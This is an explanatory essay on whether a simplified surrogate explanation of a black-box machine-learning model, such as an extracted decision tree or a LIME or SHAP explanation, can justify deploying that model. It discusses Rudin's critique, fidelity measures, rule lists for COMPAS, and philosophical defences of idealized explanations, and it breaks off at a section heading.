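# Can a post-hoc explanation justify deploying a black-box model?

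## The approved explanation and the deployed model

A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a machine-learning model, produced after the model is trained. Developers usually offer one because the model is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from an input to an output. Models of this kind estimate patients' risk of disease, inform bail and parole decisions, and control machines. In such settings, an approver such as a medical regulator or a hospital safety board has to decide whether the model may be used. An approver who cannot follow the model can sometimes examine a simpler one in its place, such as a short set of rules fitted to imitate the black box. If the rules look sound, the approver agrees to the deployment, and the black box goes into service rather than the rules.

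A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on a great many fitted numbers, so it is usually too complicated for even the engineers who trained it to comprehend. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosing how a model works would solve only the problem of secrecy.

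Some models give one answer per case, while others act repeatedly, and each action changes their next input. A model of the second kind is a policy, which *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines as a function from states to actions. One of the paper's test problems is a cart with a pole balanced on top. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and turning speed), and the action is the sideways force on the cart.

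A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate the black box and offered as its explanation. It is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an answer, but it can also be a short program. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) reduced a neural network that balances a pendulum to a one-line program, which sets the action to −12.05 times the pendulum's angle minus 5.87 times its angular velocity. The program is easy to understand. If the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, the program pushes hard to the left.

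### Extracting a surrogate

Extraction requires only the ability to feed the black box an input and observe the output. For a policy, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the black box, usually in a simulator, and collect the inputs that it meets.
2. Record the black box's output for each of them.
3. Fit a small tree or program to these pairs.
4. Run the surrogate itself and collect the inputs that it meets.
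5. Record what the black box would have done on those new inputs, add them to the data, and fit again.

The developer repeats the last two steps for several rounds and keeps the surrogate that does best on separate validation data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the reason for running the surrogate. If a learner is trained to copy an expert using only data from the expert's own runs, its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered. The data contain no example of that situation, so a second mistake becomes more likely. A copy that errs with probability ε on the expert's inputs can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if errors did not compound. The paper's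 DAgger algorithm refits the copy on the inputs the copy itself encounters, which can bring the growth back to roughly proportional to T.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama adapted this loop to decision trees in an algorithm named VIPER. Because a wrong action loses the game in some states and makes no difference in others, VIPER resamples the data before each fit so that states where a bad action could lose more future reward appear more often. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and earned perfect scores on a simplified version of the video game Pong and on the cart and pole.

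A model that gives one answer per case needs no such loop, because its output does not affect the next input. Too little data can be a problem instead. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, extracted a tree from a model of diabetes risk with training data on 404 patients, each described by 384 features. After a few questions down any branch, hardly any patients remain, so their algorithm estimates how the inputs are distributed, generates artificial patients who would reach that branch, and queries the black box about them.

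The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which surrogate and black box give the same output. With E for the surrogate (the explanation), B for the black box and n test inputs x:

fidelity = (number of test inputs with E(x) = B(x)) ÷ n

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the black box, regardless of whether the black box is correct. When the surrogate copies one of the black box's errors, its fidelity goes up.

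Fidelity also competes with simplicity. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as choosing the surrogate E that minimises L(E, B) + λR(E), where L measures the surrogate's mismatch with the black box B, R measures its complexity, and λ sets how much weight simplicity gets. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted decision trees from neural networks that steer a team of simulated drones. Trees ten questions deep reached a fidelity of 91.2%. Trees fifteen questions deep reached 97.9%, but each had about 1,800 branching points. Software can check a tree that size, but it is too large for a person to read in full. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts that bear on collisions, which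 have 8 to 15 nodes.

A larger surrogate does not necessarily agree more often with the model it approximates. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) obtained a 199-node tree from a policy that reconfigures a power grid. The tree chose the same action as the policy in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes did so in 63.3%. A surrogate may therefore be a page of rules that a clinician could follow or a model so large that only a verification program could analyze it, and its fidelity may be close to perfect or well below that.

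### Global surrogates and local explanations

The trees described so far are global surrogates. They give an output for every input the black box could receive, so they serve as an account of the whole model. Much of the work on explanation is instead about accounting for a single decision.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that starts from a single input, such as a patient's record. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, with different symptoms removed, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

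*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which also gives each input feature a value for a single prediction. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. A feature's value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known.

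Local surrogate explanations hold near the case in question and may fail elsewhere. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted a simple surrogate to a neural network around one fixed point and varied only the size of the neighbourhood. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the widest neighbourhood and a negative one in the narrower ones, so whether it appeared to raise or lower the output for the same decision depended on the neighbourhood chosen. Increasing a surrogate's "coverage", their term for the size of the region it describes, makes it either less faithful to the model or more complex.

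The two types therefore differ more in scope than in technique. *ReasonX* (2026) uses the same kind of tree for both, fitting it to the model's outputs on a whole dataset for a global surrogate or to its outputs near one instance for a local one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that a global surrogate, as a single simple model fitted to all the data, may smooth away differences in how the black box behaves for different groups of inputs.

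Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction from trust in a model that is about to be deployed. The distinction matters to an approver because approval covers decisions that nobody has made yet. To help people decide whether to trust a model, Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing them a selection of representative predictions with explanations. This can expose a bad model. They describe a text classifier that was right on 94% of held-out examples, but its explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had no bearing on the topic. An approver who sees no such fault in the sample still has to generalise from it to all other inputs. A global surrogate at least supplies an answer for each future input, so most of the argument about approval concerns global surrogates.

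### Examining one model and running another

Bastani, Kim and Bastani list three ways to open a model to inspection. A developer can deploy a readable model, or deploy a complex one and either explain each prediction or extract a global surrogate from the model. They object that a readable model is often less accurate (Rudin denies that this is generally true) and that explaining each prediction leaves someone to validate every one. They favor the global surrogate, arguing that a decision tree that approximates the model well enough mirrors its computation, so a data scientist can diagnose faults in the model by inspecting the tree.

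An approval depends entirely on that inference. The approver examines E, but B acts, so what the approver establishes about E holds for B only where the two agree. On an input where they differ, the approver has not examined the action B will take.

This problem doesn't arise if the extracted tree is deployed instead of the black box. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama meant their trees to replace the neural network, which they used only to train the trees. Their verification software found a starting position from which a tree would lose a toy version of Pong. The fault was in the policy that would actually play, and making the paddle slightly longer removed it. The problem would also disappear if E and B agreed on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that achieve this for some types of model, but they note that most surrogates match the black box only on a finite set of examples.

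In the drone study, Farooq and Iqbal verified trees, but neural networks would fly the drones, which is the more common arrangement. They translated the trees into a form that a model checker, a program that computes the probability of specified events, could process. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held, including all five that concerned safety. The computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a permitted 1%. Because they had verified an abstraction, "not neural policies directly", they also ran the networks through 10,000 simulated episodes. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes, close to the figure for the trees. The networks found all the targets in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 43.8% in the analysis of the trees. Much of the study's reassurance about the networks comes from these simulations, which test the networks directly and need no surrogate.

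Zhu and colleagues also state that proving their pendulum program safe does not automatically prove the network safe, because the network may do things the program does not capture. They address this with a shield, a runtime check that substitutes the program's action when the network's action could lead to danger.

### Three meanings of "justify"

The claim that an explanation justifies deployment can mean that the explanation is enough for approval, that it is required for approval, or that it adds some evidence in favour. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025) present all three ideas within a few pages of *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, their report on an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. In a summary of earlier work, they describe global explanations as "ensuring that the model behaves reasonably when deployed", which, read literally, means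 that an explanation is enough. They also report the view that explanation is a prerequisite for medical AI. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that explanation methods can provide evidence to support the safety of complex systems.

The claim that a model needs a surrogate to be approved is independent of the claim that a surrogate is enough to justify approval. A regulator could demand a surrogate for every model and still refuse to approve any model on that basis alone. Someone else might think a very faithful surrogate is sufficient, yet also accept a model without one after long testing. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) opposes the requirement for roughly this last reason, arguing that when a model has sufficiently proved its performance, the drawbacks of an explanation may outweigh its benefits.

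The evidential claim requires the least of an explanation, and existing safety procedures can accommodate it most easily. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes that developers for England's health service include explanations in the hazard log and the clinical safety case, where they already record a system's risks and the reasons for thinking it safe. An explanation would be one piece of supporting evidence among others, and a weak one would count for less.

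The dispute is mainly about whether a post-hoc explanation is enough to justify deployment. Rudin argues that models deployed for high-stakes decisions should themselves be interpretable. Others reply that a faithful enough surrogate model, backed by runtime checks, gives an approver adequate assurance about a black box.

### An example: the infusion pump

Consider an invented case. A hospital pump delivers a painkiller when the patient presses a button. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing, so a policy inside the pump either allows or blocks each requested dose. The policy is a neural network that takes in the patient's vital signs and recent doses, and nobody can follow its workings. The manufacturer extracts a tree with three rules:

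- If the patient's breathing rate is below a set limit, block the dose.
- If the dose would take the total for the last four hours above the prescribed maximum, block it.
- Otherwise, allow it.

The manufacturer then runs the network and the tree on 10,000 logged requests. The two models give the same answer on 9,800, a fidelity of 98%. Clinicians review the log and mark 100 requests as hazardous, meaning that a dose at that moment could have seriously harmed the patient. The tree blocks all 100.

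A safety property is a precise statement of what a system must never do. The approver's overriding safety property is that the pump must never deliver a dose in response to a hazardous request. The manufacturer submits the tree and the totals above, but no list of the network's answers to individual requests. A doctor on the approval board reads the tree's three rules and finds them sensible. The tree meets the safety property on every logged request, but the pump will run the network. How many of the 100 hazardous requests could the network have allowed?

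## The argument for approving only the model that runs

The manufacturer's submission doesn't show how many of the 100 hazardous requests the network blocked. The network could have blocked them all. It could also have allowed them all, because it disagreed with the tree on 200 requests, and those could include every hazardous one.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that every explanation of a black box has a gap of this kind. She wants developers to build an interpretable model from the start, meaning one whose form they restrict so that people can use it or so that it respects known facts about the domain. For example, a developer might limit the model to a few rules or require its risk estimate to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. Rudin gives no general definition because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain.

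### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would equal it, so nobody would need the black box. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about the black box for some inputs. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person looking at one decision cannot tell whether it is one of them. Rudin concludes that one cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

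That last inference does not follow. An unreliable explanation gives no reason to trust the black box, but an approver may have other reasons, such as years of good results. The argument works against a black box supported only by its explanation.

Two models can also produce the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program for predicting rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If so, a linear model cannot fully capture how the score depends on age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, including race may improve the linear model's fit even if COMPAS does not use race. COMPAS may still use race, since its formula is secret, but ProPublica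 could not determine the program's inputs from a model that imitated its outputs. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A difference in features matters to an approver because correlations can change. Suppose that nearly every patient in the pump's log who was breathing slowly had recently received a dose. A network that used only recent doses would then match the tree's breathing rule on almost every logged request. But it would allow a dose that the tree would block if a patient had no recent dose and was breathing slowly because of another sedative.

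Rudin also describes practical faults that a surrogate can hide. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand from a survey. If they mistype 1% of them, the chance that a survey contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Typing errors would affect a surrogate with three inputs far less, so a test of the surrogate would understate the problem. When something goes wrong, the staff also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

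### The argument applied to approval

Rudin does not set out her case as a rule for approvers, but it can be restated as one. With E for the surrogate and B for the black box, it has five steps:

1. An approval covers only what the approver has examined.
2. E and B give different outputs for some inputs.
3. Those inputs may be the ones that matter.
4. E cannot show which inputs they are.
5. Approving E therefore does not license the use of B.

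Taken literally, step 1 is too strict. Regulators approve drugs for millions of people after trials on a few thousand. This is reasonable because the people in the trial took the same drug that the public will take. Testing B on a sample of inputs can support approving B in the same way, but examining E can do so only if something connects E to B.

A proof can connect the tree to the network. Suppose someone proves that whenever the tree blocks a dose, the network blocks it too. The hospital board could then confirm that the tree's three rules block every hazardous request and conclude that the network does as well. The network might block more requests than the tree, but it would still block every hazardous one. Step 1 should therefore say that an approval covers what the approver has examined and whatever provably follows from it. However, the proof is itself an examination of the network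 in one respect, and a board that has only the tree does not have that proof.

Step 2 is true of most surrogates, but some types of model have exact surrogates, and the argument fails for those because step 2 is false.

Step 3 claims only that something is possible, and an example in Bastani and colleagues' paper introducing VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from policies, shows that it is. A policy starts in the middle of what is effectively a corridor. A large reward lies down a turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The original policy walks left and takes the turning. A copy that always walks left agrees with the original at every step but one, misses the turning and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees at every step except its last, and earns almost the full reward. A copy that agrees with the original more often can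 therefore earn much less.

Their experiment with a toy version of Pong shows the same thing in practice. The network and the 31-node tree extracted from it both earned perfect scores over 50 games. Using verification software, Bastani and colleagues then found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss it. The network did not have this fault, although they had no way of knowing whether it had others. An approver who judged the network by the tree would have rejected it for a fault it did not have. The tree could just as well have been sound and the network faulty, and 50 perfect games would not have revealed the fault.

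Step 4 is true of E on its own. A surrogate gives one output for each input and doesn't show which inputs the black box would have answered differently. An approver who can also run B is much better placed. The hospital board could run the network on the 100 hazardous requests and compare its answers with the tree's in minutes. It could do the same for any other request someone thought to write down. But it would learn the network's answer to a request nobody had thought of only when that request arrived.

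So the conclusion holds for an approver who has E and nothing that ties it to B. It does not imply that B is unsafe, and it does not rule out approving B on the basis of tests, which E might help the approver choose.

### Running the surrogate instead

An approver who is satisfied with E could simply approve E and have the developer run it. The developer then needs a reason to prefer B, and the usual one is performance. For a model that gives one answer per case, fidelity limits how much performance there is to gain. Where E and B agree, they are right or wrong together, so B can be more accurate only on inputs where they differ:

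accuracy of B − accuracy of E ≤ 1 − fidelity

At a fidelity of 98%, the pump's network can be at most two percentage points more accurate than the tree on the logged requests. Any such advantage must come from the 200 requests on which the two disagree. A developer who chooses the network for its accuracy is therefore relying on the requests for which the tree fails to reproduce the network's output.

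The limit does not apply to the rewards a policy earns over time, since one action can affect everything that follows, so the loss from replacing a policy with a tree has to be measured in experiments. The trees of Bastani and colleagues lost no reward on Atari Pong or on the cart and pole, where three nodes were enough. On a harder task, controlling a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes, far too many to read, earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. Zhu and colleagues also found that their networks outperformed the programs extracted from them.

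In return, the developer gets a model that software can check and people can repair. Bastani and colleagues removed the fault in toy Pong by adding one node at the top of the tree to make it choose a safer action in the region where it had gone wrong. They then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves up or down at some minimum speed. In Atari Pong, they measured how far a state could change before the chosen action changed. The measurement took less than three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network playing the same game, a specialised verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

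These proofs have limits. The cart-and-pole proof covers only the first ten time steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. Someone approving a tree for deployment would still have to ask whether those assumptions hold in use, but not whether the tree resembles some other model.

Speed and memory usually favour a small surrogate, but they could also be reasons to run B when the surrogate is exact but enormous. Software might verify such a tree once on a large computer, while the device that has to act has room only for the network. The developer would then have good reason to verify E and run B, and the approval would carry over because E is exact. Rudin's remark that a perfect explanation makes the original unnecessary therefore holds only if the explanation is also practical to use.

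A surrogate may not be the best simple model available, either. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned explanations into predictors by adding up the effect each explanation assigns to each feature. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On real datasets, the black boxes averaged 0.917. The predictor built from SHAP explanations scored 0.895, and a simple additive model fitted directly to the outcomes scored 0.900. A developer willing to run a simple model may therefore do slightly better by training it on the outcomes than by extracting it from a black box.

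A black-box policy can be valuable for training a simpler one. When Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree on the cart-pole task by an established trial-and-error method, it reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER's tree, which learned by copying a network, reached 200. The network was needed only for training and did not have to be deployed.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

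Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable replacement comes from CORELS, an algorithm she helped to develop. CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises the share of errors plus a penalty for each rule, and it proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions does better. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) applies it to ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict who will be charged with a new crime within two years. A typical result reads:

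- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on people whose records were not used to fit them. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time when a medium or high score is counted as predicting a new charge. The difference is well within the variation between test samples. Race was also available to CORELS, but none of the optimal lists used it.

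The comparison is strong evidence that courts do not need a secret program with more than 130 inputs for this task, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. CORELS had a local advantage because it learned its rule list from data on other people in the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys and their own knowledge. Neither method is especially accurate, since always predicting "no new charge" would be right for 54% of the people in the data. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a simple public model can match a secret one, but leaves open whether it can match a complicated one.

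A readable model can still be unfair. The rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white defendants. With the rule lists, anyone can see a likely reason, which is that black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more prior offences. People can then argue about whether a court should use age and prior offences.

### Where interpretable models match black boxes

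Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

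Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that a good interpretable model is likely to exist when a problem is noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Noise makes complicated models generalise poorly, which leads analysts to choose simpler ones. It also leaves many different models with about the same error, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Because simple functions can approximate complicated ones, a large set of good models is likely to include some simple ones. This is not guaranteed, since it depends on there being enough noise and on the simple models being flexible enough. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, which she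 classes as non-noisy.

Much of the evidence concerns generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the curves' values. A doctor can therefore see on a graph how the predicted risk changes with age. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven such models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

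*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) provides similar evidence from medicine. It compares black boxes with an explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model. The additive model scored 0.8430. XGBoost and CatBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and a large pretrained network called TabICL scored 0.8440. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 survey respondents, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

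Tabular foundation models, including TabICL, have changed the comparison since Rudin first wrote. Developers train such a network in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones. Given a new dataset, the network uses the labelled examples as context and predicts the rest without further training. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks these and other methods by Elo rating on 51 real datasets. A default random forest (a combination of many decision trees) is rated 1,000, and a method that leads another by 400 points should beat it on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the October 2026 ratings of 99 entries. The table shows some of them, with XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine in their tuned and combined versions.

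| Method | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated foundation model | 1,929 (LimiX-2) | 2,395 (Kumo-Tabular) |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Default random forest | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In classification, where the answer is a category, XGBoost's lead on the leaderboard implies that it would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 59% of datasets, and LimiX-2's lead implies about 97%. In regression, where the answer is a number, the explainable boosting machine trails even XGBoost by a wide margin. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems. Real tabular data are usually noisy in her sense, so the leaderboard is evidence against her claim as a general rule.

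Elo ratings record how often a method wins, not by how much, so TabICL's lead of 0.001 in the cardiovascular study would count as a win. But the margins on the leaderboard are not all that small. Cheng and colleagues also list how much each method's error would fall, on average, if it were replaced by the best method for each dataset. In classification, the figure is 22% for the explainable boosting machine and 20% for XGBoost. Additive models therefore come close, at least in classification, to the black boxes that were standard a few years ago, but fall clearly behind the best current ones.

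Selbæk and Hammer, whose black boxes also outscored their additive model, say their results are some evidence against Rudin but do not settle the matter. They argue that one can keep the accuracy of the black box and still get explanations that convey most of what it does. But the predictor built from SHAP reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. Much of the rest came from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and no explanation that treats features one at a time can convey those. Such an explanation would leave out, for example, the danger of a drug that is harmful only in combination with another.

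Some researchers are trying to make the newer models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a foundation model whose every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights the user can see. It was right 82.88% of the time across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL. An approver could check which past patients a prediction relied on, but a neural network still determines which patients count as similar, so part of the model remains a black box. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three.

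For language tasks, developers may not be able to choose an interpretable model over a black box. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticism of explanations but says her remedy assumed that developers still had this choice. "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree," he writes. He proposes using the language model to read documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance, to do the reasoning. In a welfare benefits decision, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency, and the Bayesian network would work out eligibility from them. This moves part of the decision into a model that people can inspect, but the facts still depend on the language model having read the documents correctly.

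### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin suggests two rules that governments could adopt. The stricter rule would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers and regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency, and developers would have to try interpretable methods before dismissing them.

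She does not expect the stricter rule to solve every problem, but she thinks it could at least stop companies from selling secret models for predicting rearrest, and possibly for credit scoring. If applied too broadly, the rule could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help. To replace the lost licence income, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

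Both rules need a definition of equal performance. The cardiovascular study, for example, set a margin of 0.005 before the comparison. A regulator could also set a margin in advance for a particular use, preferably with a measure that gives dangerous errors more weight than harmless ones.

Showing that no equally good interpretable model exists is harder. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best. A company that found one interpretable method inferior would therefore have shown very little. A useful report would have to cover several methods, and some are slow to train, particularly those that search for the smallest possible model.

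The main objection is that the proposals do not settle cases in which a black box is more accurate. The stricter rule forbids a black box only when an equally accurate readable model exists, so it does not apply to these cases. Under the weaker rule, the approver learns how large the difference in accuracy is, but not how large it must be to justify running a model that nobody can follow. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but she accepted that there might be some. The leaderboard results make such applications more likely than when she wrote. If the pump's network relieved more pain than any readable model, and its manufacturer had reported this accurately, the hospital board would have complied with both rules but would still have to decide what evidence about the network was enough to approve it.

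## What an imperfect explanation can contribute to a decision to deploy

Rudin holds explanations to a standard of perfect faithfulness. Some philosophers reject this standard because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. Others think an approver needs no explanation if tests have shown that the black box works. The hospital board considering the infusion pump could accept either reply without the other.

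### Surrogates as idealized models

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers what he calls the rationalization objection. As he reconstructs it, the objection is that surrogates probably provide no significant understanding because they compute a different function from the black box and sometimes give a different output. Fleisher accepts that surrogates differ from the black box in both ways, but denies that these differences make an explanation unlikely to provide significant understanding.

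His counterexamples come from science. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules never interact. They do, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for this, is accurate over a wider range. But a student who learns the ideal gas law still understands something true about gases. A standard model of vampire bats departs much further from reality. A bat that fails to feed one night can get regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by treating it as a repeated game in which returning favours benefits a bat in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Without those assumptions, chance and the mixing of genes would make the benefit of reciprocity hard to see.

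Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are idealizations. According to Fleisher, they typically make a model simple enough to understand, mark some factors as unimportant, and remove real influences so that one causal pattern stands out. He finds that the linear models LIME fits around single predictions do all three. Such a model is simple enough to compute by hand, sets the influence of minor features to zero, and ignores what would happen if the input changed a great deal. Ignoring large changes does little harm to a rejected loan applicant, because a small rise in income is a more realistic goal than a large one.

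Fleisher does not think these qualities prove that a surrogate is a good model, since a mistaken model can be simple too. A surrogate must also predict well, as a scientific model must. He admits that successful uses may be rare at present, partly because LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important for the same decision.

The comparison with physics is weakest when it comes to a model's limits. Physicists have measured real gases at high pressure and know that the ideal gas law fails there, so an engineer working at high pressure uses another equation. The hospital board does not know where the pump's tree fails, and could find out only by testing the network. LIME's neglect of large changes is also a drawback for an approver, who has to worry about unusual patients as well as typical ones.

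### Sullivan's test for idealizations

Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone does not discredit an explanation and asks which falsehoods are acceptable. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while it followed nitrogen from farms much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, so the cut-off had to be removed.

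Her framework has four stages. An evaluator states the purpose of the explanation, chooses a kind of idealization that suits the purpose, turns its ideals into rules that an experiment could test, and checks that the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. Sullivan tries this out on LIME and SHAP with "minimalist" idealization, which allows a model to distort only factors that make no difference to the result. She considers three possible rules, given here with E for the explanation and B for the black box:

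- **Map:** E(x) = B(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** B's decision stays the same when one removes any of the features that E treats as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** the chosen rule holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Map requires perfect faithfulness, and LIME and SHAP don't meet that standard. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best explanation method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination. Prob is easier to satisfy, but she thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. She suggests that prob could be good enough for finding faults in a model.

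The purpose matters because an explanation can suit one reader and mislead another. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change before applying again. An explanation for that purpose leaves out race and gender, which the applicant cannot change, even if one of them affected the decision most. The same explanation would mislead an approver checking for discrimination. Tekkesinoglu (2026) likewise argues in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations can deceive unintentionally because of technical limitations, readers' biases and organisations' priorities.

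Sullivan does not discuss approval of a safety-critical controller, but her test readily applies to it. The hospital board wants to know whether the network ever allows a dose in response to a hazardous request. The tree can misrepresent the network in many ways and still serve that purpose. If the network blocks some harmless requests that the tree allows, for example, the mismatch does not cause any patient to stop breathing. For hazardous requests, the board needs map rather than prob, because a tree with 98% fidelity clears a 95% threshold even if it disagrees with the network on every hazardous request.

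The board could also apply a version of elimination. The tree ignores the patient's heart rate, so an engineer could change only the heart rate in the network's input and see whether the output changes. Both checks require running the network, so the board cannot learn from the tree which differences between the two models are harmless and therefore acceptable under the idealization defence.

### Understanding a model and having grounds to release it

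Fleisher argues that a surrogate can help someone understand why a model made a decision. A person with that understanding can still have good reason not to deploy the model. In one of his examples, a classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Developers who understand this know that the classifier will fail on a wolf standing on grass.

People often have reason to use something they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. In both cases, their confidence came from observing what happened to patients who took the drug.

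*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between justifying the use of a model on a whole population and giving one person the means to challenge one decision. Justifying use has an epistemic part, which concerns whether the model's outputs are reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. Developers establish reliability by testing the model on data they did not use to train it. If the test set is large enough and resembles the cases the model will be used on, the result is a good estimate of future performance, regardless of how the model works internally.

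On this account, developers and the authorities that use the model have to show it is reliable. Members of the public cannot be expected to repeat the tests, so they depend on experts to audit the model and monitor it after release. A lay board member who can read a surrogate still needs someone with statistical training to establish how the surrogate relates to the network.

### Tested reliability in place of explanation

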